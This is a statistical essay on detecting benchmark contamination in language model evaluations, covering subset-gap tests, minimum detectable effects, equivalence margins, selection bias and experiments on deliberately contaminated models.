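A gap of more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction is significant at the 5% level. But if the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance will push the measured gap below that limit half the time. To detect a true gap 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is therefore:

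MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × SE

The table applies this to a benchmark of 1,000 questions on which a model scores 70%. The last column converts the MDE to an EPG by multiplying it by the flagged share.

| Flagged | Clean | SE of the gap | MDE for the gap | MDE as an EPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 10.4 | 29.0 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 950 | 6.6 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 900 | 4.8 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 800 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
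| 500 | 500 | 2.9 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| 800 | 200 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| 980 | 20 | 10.4 | 29.0 | 28.4 |

The precision of the gap depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, whether that group is the flagged or the clean items. For the EPG, it also matters a great deal which group is smaller. With 20 flagged questions, the test would usually detect an inflation of 0.6 points in the overall score, but with 20 clean questions it could miss an inflation of 20 points. A benchmark ten times as large, with the same shares, would divide every figure in the last three columns by about 3.2.

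### The published gaps

The formula gives these results for some of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 comparisons:

| Benchmark and model | Items in smaller group | Subset gap | SE | Gap / SE | 95% interval | MDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, GPT-3 | 526 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 6.7 to 14.5 | 5.5 |
| HellaSwag, GPT-3 | 152 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 to 13.5 | 9.3 |
| Winograd, GPT-3 | 109 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 1.0 | −3.7 to 11.7 | 11.0 |
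| LAMBADA, GPT-3 | 2,209 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −1.0 to 2.8 | 2.7 |
| QuAC, GPT-3 | 38 | −9.8 | 8.1 | −1.2 | −25.6 to 6.0 | 22.6 |
| MKSAP, GPT-4 | 200 | −2.1 | 3.4 | −0.6 | −8.8 to 4.6 | 9.5 |
| LSAT, GPT-4 | 39 | −19.5 | 8.8 | −2.2 | −36.7 to −2.3 | 24.5 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the PIQA gap, so the remaining explanations are memorization and easier questions. Brown and colleagues also marked Winograd with an asterisk, but its gap is about one standard error from zero. The HellaSwag gap is more than two standard errors from zero, although their table shows a change of 0%.

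With 38 clean items, QuAC's clean score is uncertain by about 16 points in each direction. This overstates the uncertainty, because the formula treats each answer as right or wrong, while QuAC uses F1, which gives partial scores that vary less. Miller notes that Meta's Llama 3 report made the same approximation.

For very small groups, the formula tends to err in the other direction. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that standard error bars are usually far too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. In an extreme case, AP Macroeconomics, GPT-4 answered 23 of the 30 multiple-choice questions correctly, including all four flagged ones, a gap of 27 points. According to the formula, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 12% of the time. But four questions drawn at random would all be among the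 23 correct ones 32% of the time (8,855 of the 27,405 possible draws).

### A small inflation with a lot of memorization

MKSAP's gap could be as high as 4.6 points, the top of its 95% interval. Since the rule flagged 18.5% of the questions, a gap that large would inflate GPT-4's overall score of 74.7% by only 0.8 points. This 0.8-point limit holds only if the rule found the contaminated questions and those questions were no harder than the rest. Under those assumptions, the comparison supports OpenAI's claim that contamination had little effect on this score.

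It says much less about how many answers GPT-4 had memorized, because the model would have answered most of those questions correctly anyway. Suppose it memorized a share m of the flagged questions and would otherwise have done as well on them as on the clean ones, where its score is C. Then:

subset gap = m × (1 − C)

With C at 75.1%, a gap of 4.6 points corresponds to GPT-4 having memorized 18% of the flagged questions, or 37 out of 200. If it had memorized 76, the true gap would be about 9.5 points, and the test would still fail to detect it one time in five.

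False positives make memorization even harder to detect. If only a tenth of the flagged items are contaminated, the gap shrinks to a tenth and the test needs about 100 times as many items. That share may be realistic, since only about a tenth of FLAN's flagged PIQA items had matches in both the goal and the solution. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive the same inverse-square relationship between the contaminated share and the number of items needed for tests that look for signs of memorization in a model's behavior. They also found that a simple planning formula based on the normal distribution failed in all nine setups that passed their validity checks, and that simulating the actual test worked better.

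### Showing that two scores are close enough

A non-significant gap may mean that the two groups have nearly the same score, or that the test was too weak to detect a difference. Winograd and LAMBADA both have gaps of about one standard error, so neither is significant. But the confidence interval for Winograd extends to almost 12 points, while the one for LAMBADA ends below 3.

To support a claim that two scores are close, researchers can use an equivalence test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain the usual procedure:

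1. Before looking at the data, the researcher states the largest difference that would be too small to matter. This is the margin.

2. One test asks whether the data rule out a difference above the upper margin. A second asks whether they rule out one below the lower margin.

3. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researcher concludes that the scores are equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it.

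If OpenAI had set an equivalence margin of ±3 points for the subset gap, LAMBADA would pass, because its 90% interval (0.9 ± 1.645 × 0.965, or −0.7 to 2.5) falls within that margin. Winograd's interval, −2.5 to 10.5, would fail, and MKSAP's, −7.7 to 3.5, would fail even with a margin of ±5. For Winograd and MKSAP, the data establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

OpenAI set no such margin, and choosing one after seeing the scores makes the test less convincing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which faces the same problem, calls limits derived from the data "exclusion bounds" instead of declaring equivalence. The LAMBADA scores give an exclusion bound of 2.5 points, meaning they rule out a larger gap. A 2.5-point gap would still allow for a lot of memorization. GPT-3 scored 86.0% on the clean passages, so a gap of that size would correspond to memorizing 18% of the flagged ones,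 or nearly 400 passages.

The result also depends on how wide the margin is. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses ±5 points because the differences between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and repeats the test with ±3 and ±7. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares Korean and English versions of puzzles, uses ±10 and finds the two versions equivalent for 12 models, although four of those models had small but significant differences. At the 20% threshold, the larger Llama 2 model's scores on flagged and clean MMLU questions differ by 5.5 points, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 7.3. That gap is five standard errors from zero, but the scores would still count as equivalent with a margin of ±10.

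A sensible margin for a benchmark result would be well below the developer's claimed lead. GPT-3 beat the previous best PIQA score by 3.4 points, so OpenAI might have accepted 1 point of inflation. With 29% of the items flagged, that corresponds to a gap of 3.5 points between the flagged and clean subsets. Brown and colleagues' rough limit, a drop of 1% or 2% in the clean score, did not account for chance.

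For an equivalence test to have an 80% chance of passing when the true gap is zero, the margin has to be at least 2.93 standard errors. At 70% accuracy, a margin of ±3 points requires about 4,000 flagged and 4,000 clean items, and ±2 points requires about 9,000 of each.

Comparing two models on the same questions takes far fewer items, because differences in difficulty affect both models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Amogh Singh, 2026) calculates that showing a compressed model is within 2 points of the original on MMLU takes 2,164 questions if the analysis compares the models question by question, but 7,727 if it treats the two runs as separate samples. Both figures should be about 38% higher, because the stated chance of success when the true difference is zero is 80%, but the formula gives 60%. The paper also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent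 to its original and found that none had stated a margin in advance.

A subset comparison can't be paired this way, because the flagged and clean subsets contain different questions. Rewording the test makes pairing possible. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compare each model's answers to the original and reworded versions of the same questions. They report an MDE of 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points across four benchmarks, so readers can judge how large an effect a negative result could have missed.

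### Questions about the same passage

The formula assumes that each question provides independent information. In a reading test, ten questions may be about one passage, and one misreading may lead to several wrong answers. Those ten questions then provide less information than ten questions about ten different passages.

Miller adjusts for this with clustered standard errors, which allow for correlated scores within a passage. He compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks, using Anthropic models. The last column of the table shows how many independent questions would be equally informative, calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors.

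| Benchmark | Questions | Groups of related questions | Clustered SE / ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

In MGSM, a group consists of translations of one math problem.

This could change the interpretation of GPT-3's result on DROP. The 7.5-point gap is 3.8 ordinary standard errors from zero, but it would be only about 1.2 if Miller's ratio of 3.05 applied to the gap as well. At DROP's average of 16 questions per passage, the 638 clean questions would come from only about 40 passages. Brown and colleagues attributed the gap to a different distribution of questions, but a few unusually hard passages among the clean items might be enough to produce it.

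The ratio for GPT-3 may differ, since it depends on the model and on how the rule divides the passages. Contamination rules tend to make the problem worse, because a match in the passage flags every question about it. If each passage had both flagged and clean questions, its difficulty would affect both groups and partly cancel out. QuAC also has several questions per passage, so its 38 clean items may be even less informative than 38 independent items would be.

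### Combining several benchmarks

Pooling benchmarks increases the number of items. GPT-4's weighted average gap across the 26 multiple-choice exams with a nonzero result is −1.0 points, with a 95% interval of about −5.6 to 3.6. The MDE is 6.5 points, compared with 9.5 for MKSAP alone.

But positive and negative gaps can cancel out in the average. GPT-3 scored 10.6 points higher on PIQA's flagged items and 7.4 points lower on the flagged items of RACE-m, a reading test for middle-school students. Both gaps are more than two standard errors from zero. Their average, weighted by the number of flagged items, is about 3 points, which describes neither benchmark. Differences can also cancel out within a single benchmark. In one of Amogh Singh's comparisons, two compressed models differed by only 0.58 points on GSM8K, although only one of them was right on 17.7% of the questions.

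One check for cancellation is to divide each exam's gap by its standard error, square the result, and add up the squares. If the flags were random, each exam would contribute about 1 on average, for a total of about 26. The total for the GPT-4 exams is about 16, so their gaps vary no more than chance would predict. Only the LSAT has a gap of more than two standard errors, which is unsurprising among 26 exams. Stock phrases in logic puzzles might explain its 19.5-point deficit, but chance alone could explain it. The check is weak for exams with few flagged questions, so it could miss real differences among them.

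### Fifty sentences of ancient Egyptian

A very small comparison can find an effect if the effect is large. Toutou, Harb and Basta (2026), in *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation*, examined a test of translation from hieroglyphs into German with 50 usable sentences. For 16 of them, the German translation also appeared in the training data, leaving 34 clean ones. Five models scored between 29 and 47 BLEU points higher on the contaminated sentences.

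With right-or-wrong scoring and 70% accuracy, groups of 16 and 34 items would have a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 39 points. BLEU needs a different calculation, but the published confidence intervals imply an MDE of about 41 BLEU points for the weakest result. A contamination effect of 10 points would almost certainly have gone unnoticed.

Toutou and colleagues write that the intervals for contaminated and clean sentences do not overlap for any model, but in their table the publicly released model's intervals do overlap, at 37.9 to 88.0 and 16.2 to 43.6. The difference can still be significant when intervals overlap. Combining the two intervals gives a standard error of roughly 15 points, so the released model's gap of 29 points is about two standard errors from zero. The largest gap, 47 points, is about four standard errors from zero.

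They also cite the consistent results across five models as a sign of robustness. But all five models translated the same 50 sentences, so if the contaminated ones happened to be unusually easy, the gap would have been larger for every model. The sentences come from only 33 documents, which may further reduce the independent information.

The contaminated translations were also shorter, averaging 4.1 words compared with 5.8, and most were stock medical instructions such as "Werde getrunken" ("be drunk"). A larger test would narrow the confidence intervals, but it would not make those sentences as hard to translate as the others.

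## When clean items are easier or harder to begin with

The subset gap is the sum of two effects. Let F be a model's score on the flagged items and C its score on the clean ones. Let F₀ be the score it would have had on the flagged items if they had not been in its training data. Then:

subset gap = F − C = (F − F₀) + (F₀ − C)

The term F − F₀ is the memorization effect, and F₀ − C is the selection difference. A developer can measure F and C, but measuring F₀ would take a second model trained without the flagged items.

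| Example | Clean score | Flagged score without contamination | Flagged score measured | Memorization effect | Selection difference | Subset gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden memorization | 75% | 65% | 75% | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| No memorization | 75% | 85% | 85% | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The comparison gives the wrong answer in both cases. Hidden memorization leaves no gap between the clean and contaminated scores. With no memorization, the published score is correct, but if the rule flags 30% of the questions, the estimated performance gain (EPG) is 3 points instead of zero.

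A larger sample only makes the developer more certain of a gap that has nothing to do with contamination. In the no-memorization example, the 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from 4.8 to 15.2 points with 1,000 questions and from 9.5 to 10.5 with 100,000.

### Why copied questions differ from the rest

Older questions have had more time to spread, and question writers' habits change. Roberts and colleagues found that the median length of the public test inputs on Codeforces rose from 18 characters before GPT-4's training cutoff to 38 after it. Popular topics also appear in many other documents, so a model may know the answer without having seen the question. But people also post questions online because they are hard.

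An item's source and length can also make the clean subset easier or harder. The GPT-3 team suspected that PIQA items copied from web pages may have been easier. A rule that flags an item after a single match flags long items more often.

A difference in subject mix can by itself produce a large gap between flagged and clean scores. In their MMLU audit, Reddy M and Karmakar flagged six of the nine philosophy questions they checked, compared with 13.8% of all questions. In a separate experiment, the six models they tested averaged 82.3% on history and 41.6% on mathematics. If three-quarters of the flagged questions were history and the rest mathematics, and the clean questions had the opposite mix, the flagged score would be about 20 points higher without any memorization.

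A benchmark's design also affects which items match. One problem in the programming benchmark MBPP asks for the closest number smaller than n, and its reference solution just returns n − 1. Such a short program turns up in any large collection of code, so a search for matching solutions tends to flag problems with simple solutions.

### Reference models

Testing a model that has not seen the flagged items can show how hard they are. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two public training corpora for programs that matched the reference solutions of MBPP and HumanEval in wording or structure. One corpus, the Stack, had perfect matches for 104 of MBPP's 500 test problems. StarCoderBase, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of these and 33.8% of the others.

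CodeGen-NL, a model of similar size, was trained on the Pile, which contained matches for only two of the 104 copied problems. It solved 11.5% of the copied problems and about 22% of the others. The copied problems were therefore harder than average for a model that had mostly not seen them, so the 37-point gap for StarCoderBase probably understates the effect of exposure. It is uncertain by how much, because CodeGen-NL was much weaker at programming.

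This check fails on HumanEval. CodeGen-NL was supposed to measure the difficulty of the 31 problems with matches in the Stack, but its own training data, the Pile, had matches for 16 of them.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use reference models without flagging any items. Their test compares the original benchmark with a second one:

1. They choose a reference benchmark for the same ability and score a set of reference models on both. Their set has 20 models, plus one that guesses at random.

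2. They sort the models' scores on each benchmark, pair them from lowest to highest and fit a smooth curve. The curve converts a score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original, which corrects for the difference in difficulty.

3. They subtract the expected score from the tested model's actual score. If a model gets 60% on the reference benchmark, the curve predicts 37% on the original and the model gets 72%, the estimated inflation is 35 points.

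4. They repeat the calculation with resampled questions and reference models to see how much the estimate varies by chance.

The test measures one of three types of contamination, depending on the reference benchmark. Reworded versions of the original questions reveal syntax-specific contamination, where the model's advantage depends on the exact wording. Newly written questions of the same kind reveal sample-specific contamination, where the advantage may remain after rewording but does not extend to new questions. An existing benchmark for the same task reveals benchmark-specific contamination, which Dekoninck and colleagues consider the least serious.

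On GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 39.0%, about 8 points more than its score on new questions predicted. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 36 points more than its results on MathQA predicted. But GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA requires an immediate multiple-choice answer. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference between the tests explains Phi-2's 36-point gap.

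Meta's estimated performance gain (EPG) from contamination for Llama 3 70B on HellaSwag was 14.8 points, while ConStat estimates 2.9 points using new questions. The figures may come from different releases of the model, but that would hardly explain such a large difference. Either most of Meta's estimate reflects easier questions, or the reference models had memorized HellaSwag too.

The method assumes the reference models are clean. If the same web pages raised every reference model's score on the original benchmark by 8 points, the curve would count those 8 points as a difference in difficulty. A model with 10 points of inflation would then appear to have 2. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each reference model against the others and removed Mistral 7B, but kept two Llama models they thought were probably contaminated. Keeping them reduces false alarms but makes real contamination easier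 to miss.

Clean reference models can be hard to find. Xiao and Cheng compared models' dates with benchmarks' release dates and found no clean model for 9 of 11 benchmarks in a set of 12 models. In a set of 69 models, the clean ones were few, old and weak. The estimated effect on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on how they weighted the questions.

### Rewritten questions

Comparing each question with a rewritten version of itself avoids the problem of flagged questions being easier than clean ones, but it assumes that the new wording is as hard as the old. Anthropic's CharXiv test, which also changed the answers, relied on the same assumption.

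Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o write a paraphrase of each of 100 MMLU questions, along with an indirect version that described the key people or things instead of naming them. Six models averaged 61.5% accuracy on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

| Subject | Original | Indirect | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 82.3% | 80.2% | 2.1 |
| Law | 63.5% | 43.7% | 19.8 |
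| Computer science | 67.7% | 54.1% | 13.5 |
| Mathematics | 41.6% | 36.5% | 5.1 |
| Biology | 79.2% | 70.8% | 8.3 |
| Ethics | 61.5% | 41.6% | 19.8 |

They link the large drops in law and ethics to high contamination, but their figures support this only weakly. The ethics questions came from MMLU's Moral Scenarios, while the high overlap they cite was in Philosophy and Moral Disputes. Neither Moral Scenarios nor Professional Law is among the 15 most contaminated subjects they list. When choosing questions to rewrite, they also left out the ones they had checked for overlap, so nobody knows which of the 100 rewritten questions were contaminated.

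The drops are uncertain. Each subject had about 17 questions, so a drop of 19.8 points is three or four questions per model. The results by subject imply an average of 66.0% on the original questions, but the results by model give 61.5%. The overall drop is therefore 11.5 points based on the subject results, or 7.0 based on the model results.

Some of the rewritten questions may also have been harder. If a question describes a court case instead of naming it, the model must first identify the case. But GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals, perhaps because the wording suited it.

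Xiao and Cheng found a clearer example of this problem in the data that Dekoninck's team had released. Rewording HellaSwag lowered clean models' scores by about 21 points, as much as it lowered the scores of deliberately contaminated models. They therefore compared each public model's drop with the median drop across 47 models. Only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairs showed an unusual advantage on the original questions over both the reworded and the newly written ones. This correction cannot detect contamination that all the models share.

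A developer that has already flagged its test items could reword both the flagged and the clean ones. Suppose the score on flagged items then falls from 80% to 68%, and the score on clean items falls from 70% to 66%. If rewording makes both groups harder by the same amount, it accounts for 4 points of each drop, and the other 8 points on the flagged items come from memorized wording.

This test would still not detect memorization that survives rewording. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on reworded GSM8K test questions, which inflated its score by about 50 points. Their test with reworded questions detected no contamination, while their test with new questions estimated the inflation at 56 points.

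### Questions from before and after the cutoff

A model can't have memorized a question that appeared after its training data ended. Comparing older questions with newer ones therefore needs no overlap rule, but it assumes the newer questions are not harder for some other reason.

Roberts and colleagues measured how strongly GPT-4's success on Codeforces problems was linked to their GitHub mentions, holding difficulty constant, and compared this link for problems from before and after the cutoff rather than comparing two average scores. For problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4's odds of passing a test case rose by 3.9% to 5.1% (95% interval) with each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the GitHub count. For later problems, the interval was −1.4% to 1.4%. The intervals are far apart, so the smaller number of newer problems doesn't explain the change.

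Harder problems would lower GPT-4's scores after the cutoff, but they wouldn't obviously remove its advantage on popular problems. However, the team counted GitHub mentions in July 2023, when the newest problems were only weeks old. A low count could mean a problem was new rather than unpopular, which would weaken the relationship between mentions and scores even without memorization. The evidence is less clear for GPT-3.5, whose advantage fell from 2.5% to 1.4%, with overlapping intervals.

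Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, shows how a date split can fail. On the older puzzles, the same increase in GitHub mentions raised GPT-4's odds of success by 47.8%. GPT-4 solved none of the 72 newer puzzles in the analysis, so the relationship couldn't be estimated for them. GPT-4 could have done better on the older puzzles because it had memorized them, or because the newer ones were too hard for it.

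### Matching flagged and clean items

A developer can also pair each flagged item with a clean one of similar age, length, subject and difficulty, or compare the two groups within bands of difficulty. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, whether or not they are flagged. If 80% of the flagged questions are easy but only 40% of the clean ones are, the overall scores are 84% and 72%, even though there is no gap within either band.

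This works only if the chosen features capture every difference that affects the score. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing benchmarks, groups SWE-bench Verified problems by estimated repair time. For each of the ten top-ranked submissions, removing the contaminated problems lowered the score by more than 20% on problems that take one to four hours, but by less than 10% on shorter ones. *BenchChecker* concludes that models rely more on memorization for harder problems.

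But these drops are relative, so a 5-point fall is a 20% drop from a score of 25% but only a 6% drop from a score of 80%. The bands are also wide. A one-hour repair may be much easier than a four-hour one, so flagged and clean problems in the same band could still differ in difficulty.

Wei and colleagues tested a related correction on their pair of 8-billion-parameter models, where the uncontaminated model provided the correct score. They used another model, Qwen3 8B, to predict whether the tested model would have answered each question correctly without contamination. The more likely a question was to have been memorized, the more weight they gave to this prediction and the less to the model's actual answer. They compared this method with one that only gave less weight to questions that were probably memorized. The table shows typical errors on MMLU, in percentage points, when 30% of the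 questions were heavily contaminated.

| Contaminated questions | No correction | Less weight on memorized questions | Predictions in place of memorized answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

Using predicted difficulty worked well for questions of medium difficulty, but it left about half the error when the contaminated questions were hard. Predictions of difficulty tend to lie too close to the average. One predictor was off by only 0.3 points across all of MMLU, but by more than 20 points on the easiest and hardest groups of questions. Matching on such an estimate would leave much of the selection difference in place.

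If a developer chose at random which test questions to include in the training data, the clean and contaminated groups would differ in difficulty only by chance, and a larger sample would tend to shrink that difference. Wei and colleagues propose deliberately inserting some test questions, mainly to calibrate methods that detect memorization.

### Many differences close to zero

The GPT-3 team thought hidden memorization was unlikely because so many benchmarks showed almost no change in score. For memorization to stay hidden, a difference in difficulty between clean and contaminated items would have to cancel out its effect on one benchmark after another.

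The subset gaps give this argument some support. Outside translation and word puzzles, 12 benchmarks in GPT-3's table have at least 300 items in each group, and eight of them have a gap of less than 2 points in either direction.

Suppose memorization added 5 points to the gap on each of eight benchmarks, while the selection differences varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. Ignoring sampling error, each gap would have a 19% chance of being within 2 points of zero, and there would be about a 1 in 500,000 chance that all eight were. Without memorization, those chances would be 31% and about 1 in 11,500. Eight gaps that small would be rare in both cases, but about 44 times as likely without memorization.

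The calculation assumes that the selection differences are independent across benchmarks. A shared cause could make them negative on every benchmark, for example if GPT-3's rule flagged long items more often and the model did worse on long items. If the selection differences averaged −5 points with a standard deviation of 1 point, they would hide the 5 points of memorization on all eight benchmarks 69% of the time. But GPT-3's gaps on PIQA and RACE-m were large and in opposite directions, which suggests that the selection differences were not uniform and supports the GPT-3 team's argument.

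The argument also requires enough real contamination in the flagged items for memorization to measurably affect scores. Among the benchmarks with small gaps, LAMBADA is the main one known to meet this condition. Cancellation on a single benchmark is not especially unlikely, since under the same assumptions a 5-point memorization effect would leave a gap of less than 2 points about one time in five.

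## Tests on models known to be contaminated

Researchers can check a subset comparison by training two models on the same documents and adding test items to only one model's data. Apart from random variation between training runs, the difference in their scores is the effect of contamination, which a good subset comparison should detect.

### Small models trained on the test

Jiang and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. For a second version, they added the text of every test item to the training data. For a third, they added each text followed by the test prompt and the correct answer. The table gives the average of three training runs per version. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and UniEval automatically rates qualities such as coherence and fluency.

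| Test | Measure | No test data | Text only | Text, prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (positive or negative sentences) | Accuracy | 48.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU | Accuracy | 22.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 |
| SQuAD | F1 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| CNN and Daily Mail (news summaries) | ROUGE-1 | 24.8 | 26.8 | 28.8 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | UniEval, overall | 0.597 | 0.617 | 0.700 |

The answers helped most on SQuAD and the news summaries. The other two tests, MMLU and SST-2, are not very informative because the models were too weak for them. All three MMLU scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, and always answering "positive" would have scored 56% on SST-2.

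Scores on SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD rose until the training data contained about ten copies of the test, then declined. With 20 copies, some scores were lower than the uncontaminated model's. Jiang and colleagues say this pattern may not hold for every dataset.

### Four subsets with similar scores

The team then divided SQuAD and the news summaries into Llama 2's four subsets, using lower and higher overlap thresholds of 70% and 90% for SQuAD and 75% and 85% for the summaries. The contaminated model here is the one that was trained on the answers. The last column gives the difference between the two models' scores.

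| Test and subset | Items | Uncontaminated model | Contaminated model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, clean | 571 | 9.09 | 9.92 | 0.83 |
| SQuAD, not clean | 9,999 | 9.61 | 11.39 | 1.78 |
| SQuAD, not dirty | 9,741 | 9.59 | 11.37 | 1.78 |
| SQuAD, dirty | 856 | 9.24 | 10.21 | 0.97 |
| CNN, clean | 704 | 0.5743 | 0.6495 | 0.0752 |
| CNN, not clean | 10,786 | 0.5920 | 0.6986 | 0.1066 |
| CNN, not dirty | 9,203 | 0.5898 | 0.6950 | 0.1052 |
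| CNN, dirty | 2,287 | 0.5955 | 0.6978 | 0.1023 |

Contamination raised the score in every subset, but the dirty items did not score noticeably higher than the rest. The contaminated model scored 1.16 points lower on SQuAD's dirty items than on the rest, and only 0.003 higher on the dirty news articles. But it scored lower on the clean items than on the others, by 1.5 points on SQuAD and 0.049 on the summaries. Under Meta's standard for Llama 2, a dataset counted as affected only if both comparisons pointed to contamination, so SQuAD would have counted as unaffected.

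The split could not have separated seen items from unseen ones, because the team had inserted every item into the training data. A search of that data should have found 100% overlap for every item, but SQuAD's clean items have an average overlap of 67%, and the item counts and average overlap are the same for both models. The team therefore seems to have measured overlap with the original documents only.

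The experiment shows that subsets can have similar scores even when all of them are inflated, so similar scores don't establish that inflation is small. It doesn't show that the comparison fails when only some items are contaminated and the rule can find them. A rule applied to this model's actual training data would have flagged every item, and the developer would at least have known that there was no clean subset to compare.

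Jiang and colleagues also tested the overlap rules by deleting the flagged documents and training again. In some runs they removed more than 30% of the tokens, yet the model performed about as well as before. They concluded that many of the deleted documents had not been contaminated in any way that mattered.

### How wrong labels shrink the gap

The effect of labeling errors is easy to calculate if the two groups are equally difficult. Let B be the score both groups would have had without contamination, and E the average number of points that contamination adds on a contaminated item. Let a be the share of flagged items that are really contaminated, and b the share of clean items that are. Then:

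flagged score = B + aE

clean score = B + bE

subset gap = E × (a − b)

If contamination adds 20 points, and 30% of the flagged items and 10% of the clean ones are contaminated, the gap is 20 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 4 points. Other error rates give these gaps for the same 20-point effect:

| Contaminated among flagged | Contaminated among clean | Subset gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20 |
| 30% | 0% | 6 |
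| 30% | 10% | 4 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 30% | −4 |

Jiang and colleagues' experiment is in the fourth row. The case in the last row could arise if a rule flags famous passages paired with new questions but misses reworded questions with their answers.

A 4-point gap takes 25 times as many items to detect as a 20-point one, or about 2,060 in each group at 70% accuracy.

The EPG shrinks too. If the rule in the 4-point example flags 20% of the benchmark, contamination adds 20 × (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 2.8 points to the published score. The EPG is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points, less than a third of the actual increase.

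### Reworded tests

A 2023 experiment showed how much contamination a clean subset could hide. In *Catch me if you can!*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) presented a 13-billion-parameter model trained on a version of the MMLU test that a language model had reworded. The model scored 85.9% on MMLU, about as well as GPT-4. When they checked its training data with OpenAI's overlap method, they found no contamination.

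The accompanying paper, *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, reports that the training raised Llama 2 13B's score from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. A programming version of the model rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval. Even training on a Chinese translation of MMLU raised the English score to 80.9%.

An overlap rule would flag none of these reworded items, so the EPG would be zero by definition. However, the training exposure was extreme. For MMLU, the team trained on the reworded test 16 times, so the result shows the possible effect of hidden contamination but not how common it is. The team also searched parts of two public training corpora and found reworded or copied versions of 8% to 18% of HumanEval.

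### Training examples that pose the same task

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for a broader kind of duplicate, the semantic duplicate. They used embeddings to find the closest training examples for each test item, then had language models judge whether learning to solve each example would be enough to solve the item. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems.

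The CodeForces figure is sensitive to the judges' mistakes, because a problem counts if any of its 100 closest matches in a dataset passes. If the judges wrongly passed 1% of unrelated pairs, 63% of problems would have a false duplicate among 100 matches. The first judge wrongly passed up to 5.5% in a hand-labeled sample, and the team had a second model check its positive results. The share of CodeForces problems whose single closest match was a duplicate, 28.4%, is more reliable. For MBPP, the judges counted 40% of the close matches as duplicates, far more than errors at these rates would produce.

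The overlap rules for GPT-3 and GPT-4 flagged at most 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. An item with many duplicates is flagged if any one of them matches, so the rules may flag a larger share of items than of pairs. But if every MBPP problem has a duplicate, as the search suggests, b is 100% and no rule can produce a clean subset.

### When unseen items gain too

The formula for wrong labels assumes that contamination of some items doesn't change a model's scores on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this assumption by training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half a benchmark and scoring it on both halves. MuSR tests reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries. Gains are in percentage points over the model's score before this training.

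| Benchmark and training material | Gain, seen half | Gain, unseen half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 21.9 | 21.3 | 0.6 |
| MuSR, most heavily altered copies | 21.5 | 21.9 | −0.4 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 16.6 | 2.4 | 14.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 8.7 | 7.2 | 1.5 |

With perfect labels, a subset comparison would find the exact copies of MBPP and almost nothing else. If uncontaminated items gain S points, the formula becomes:

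subset gap = (E − S) × (a − b)

On MuSR, E and S are nearly equal, so the gap disappears however good the labels are. On ZebraLogic, by contrast, semantic duplicates barely raised scores, and the most heavily altered ones lowered them by more than 8 points.

The team also tried a lower dose, mixing four altered copies of each of 125 MuSR questions into a set of 10,000 training examples. After ten passes, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 13 to 17 points higher on those questions than the same models trained on clean examples. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions, so a comparison of the two halves would show a gap of only 3 to 6 points. Spiesberger and colleagues call this dose realistic, but they took the rate from MBPP, and MuSR had no natural duplicates in Olmo's data.

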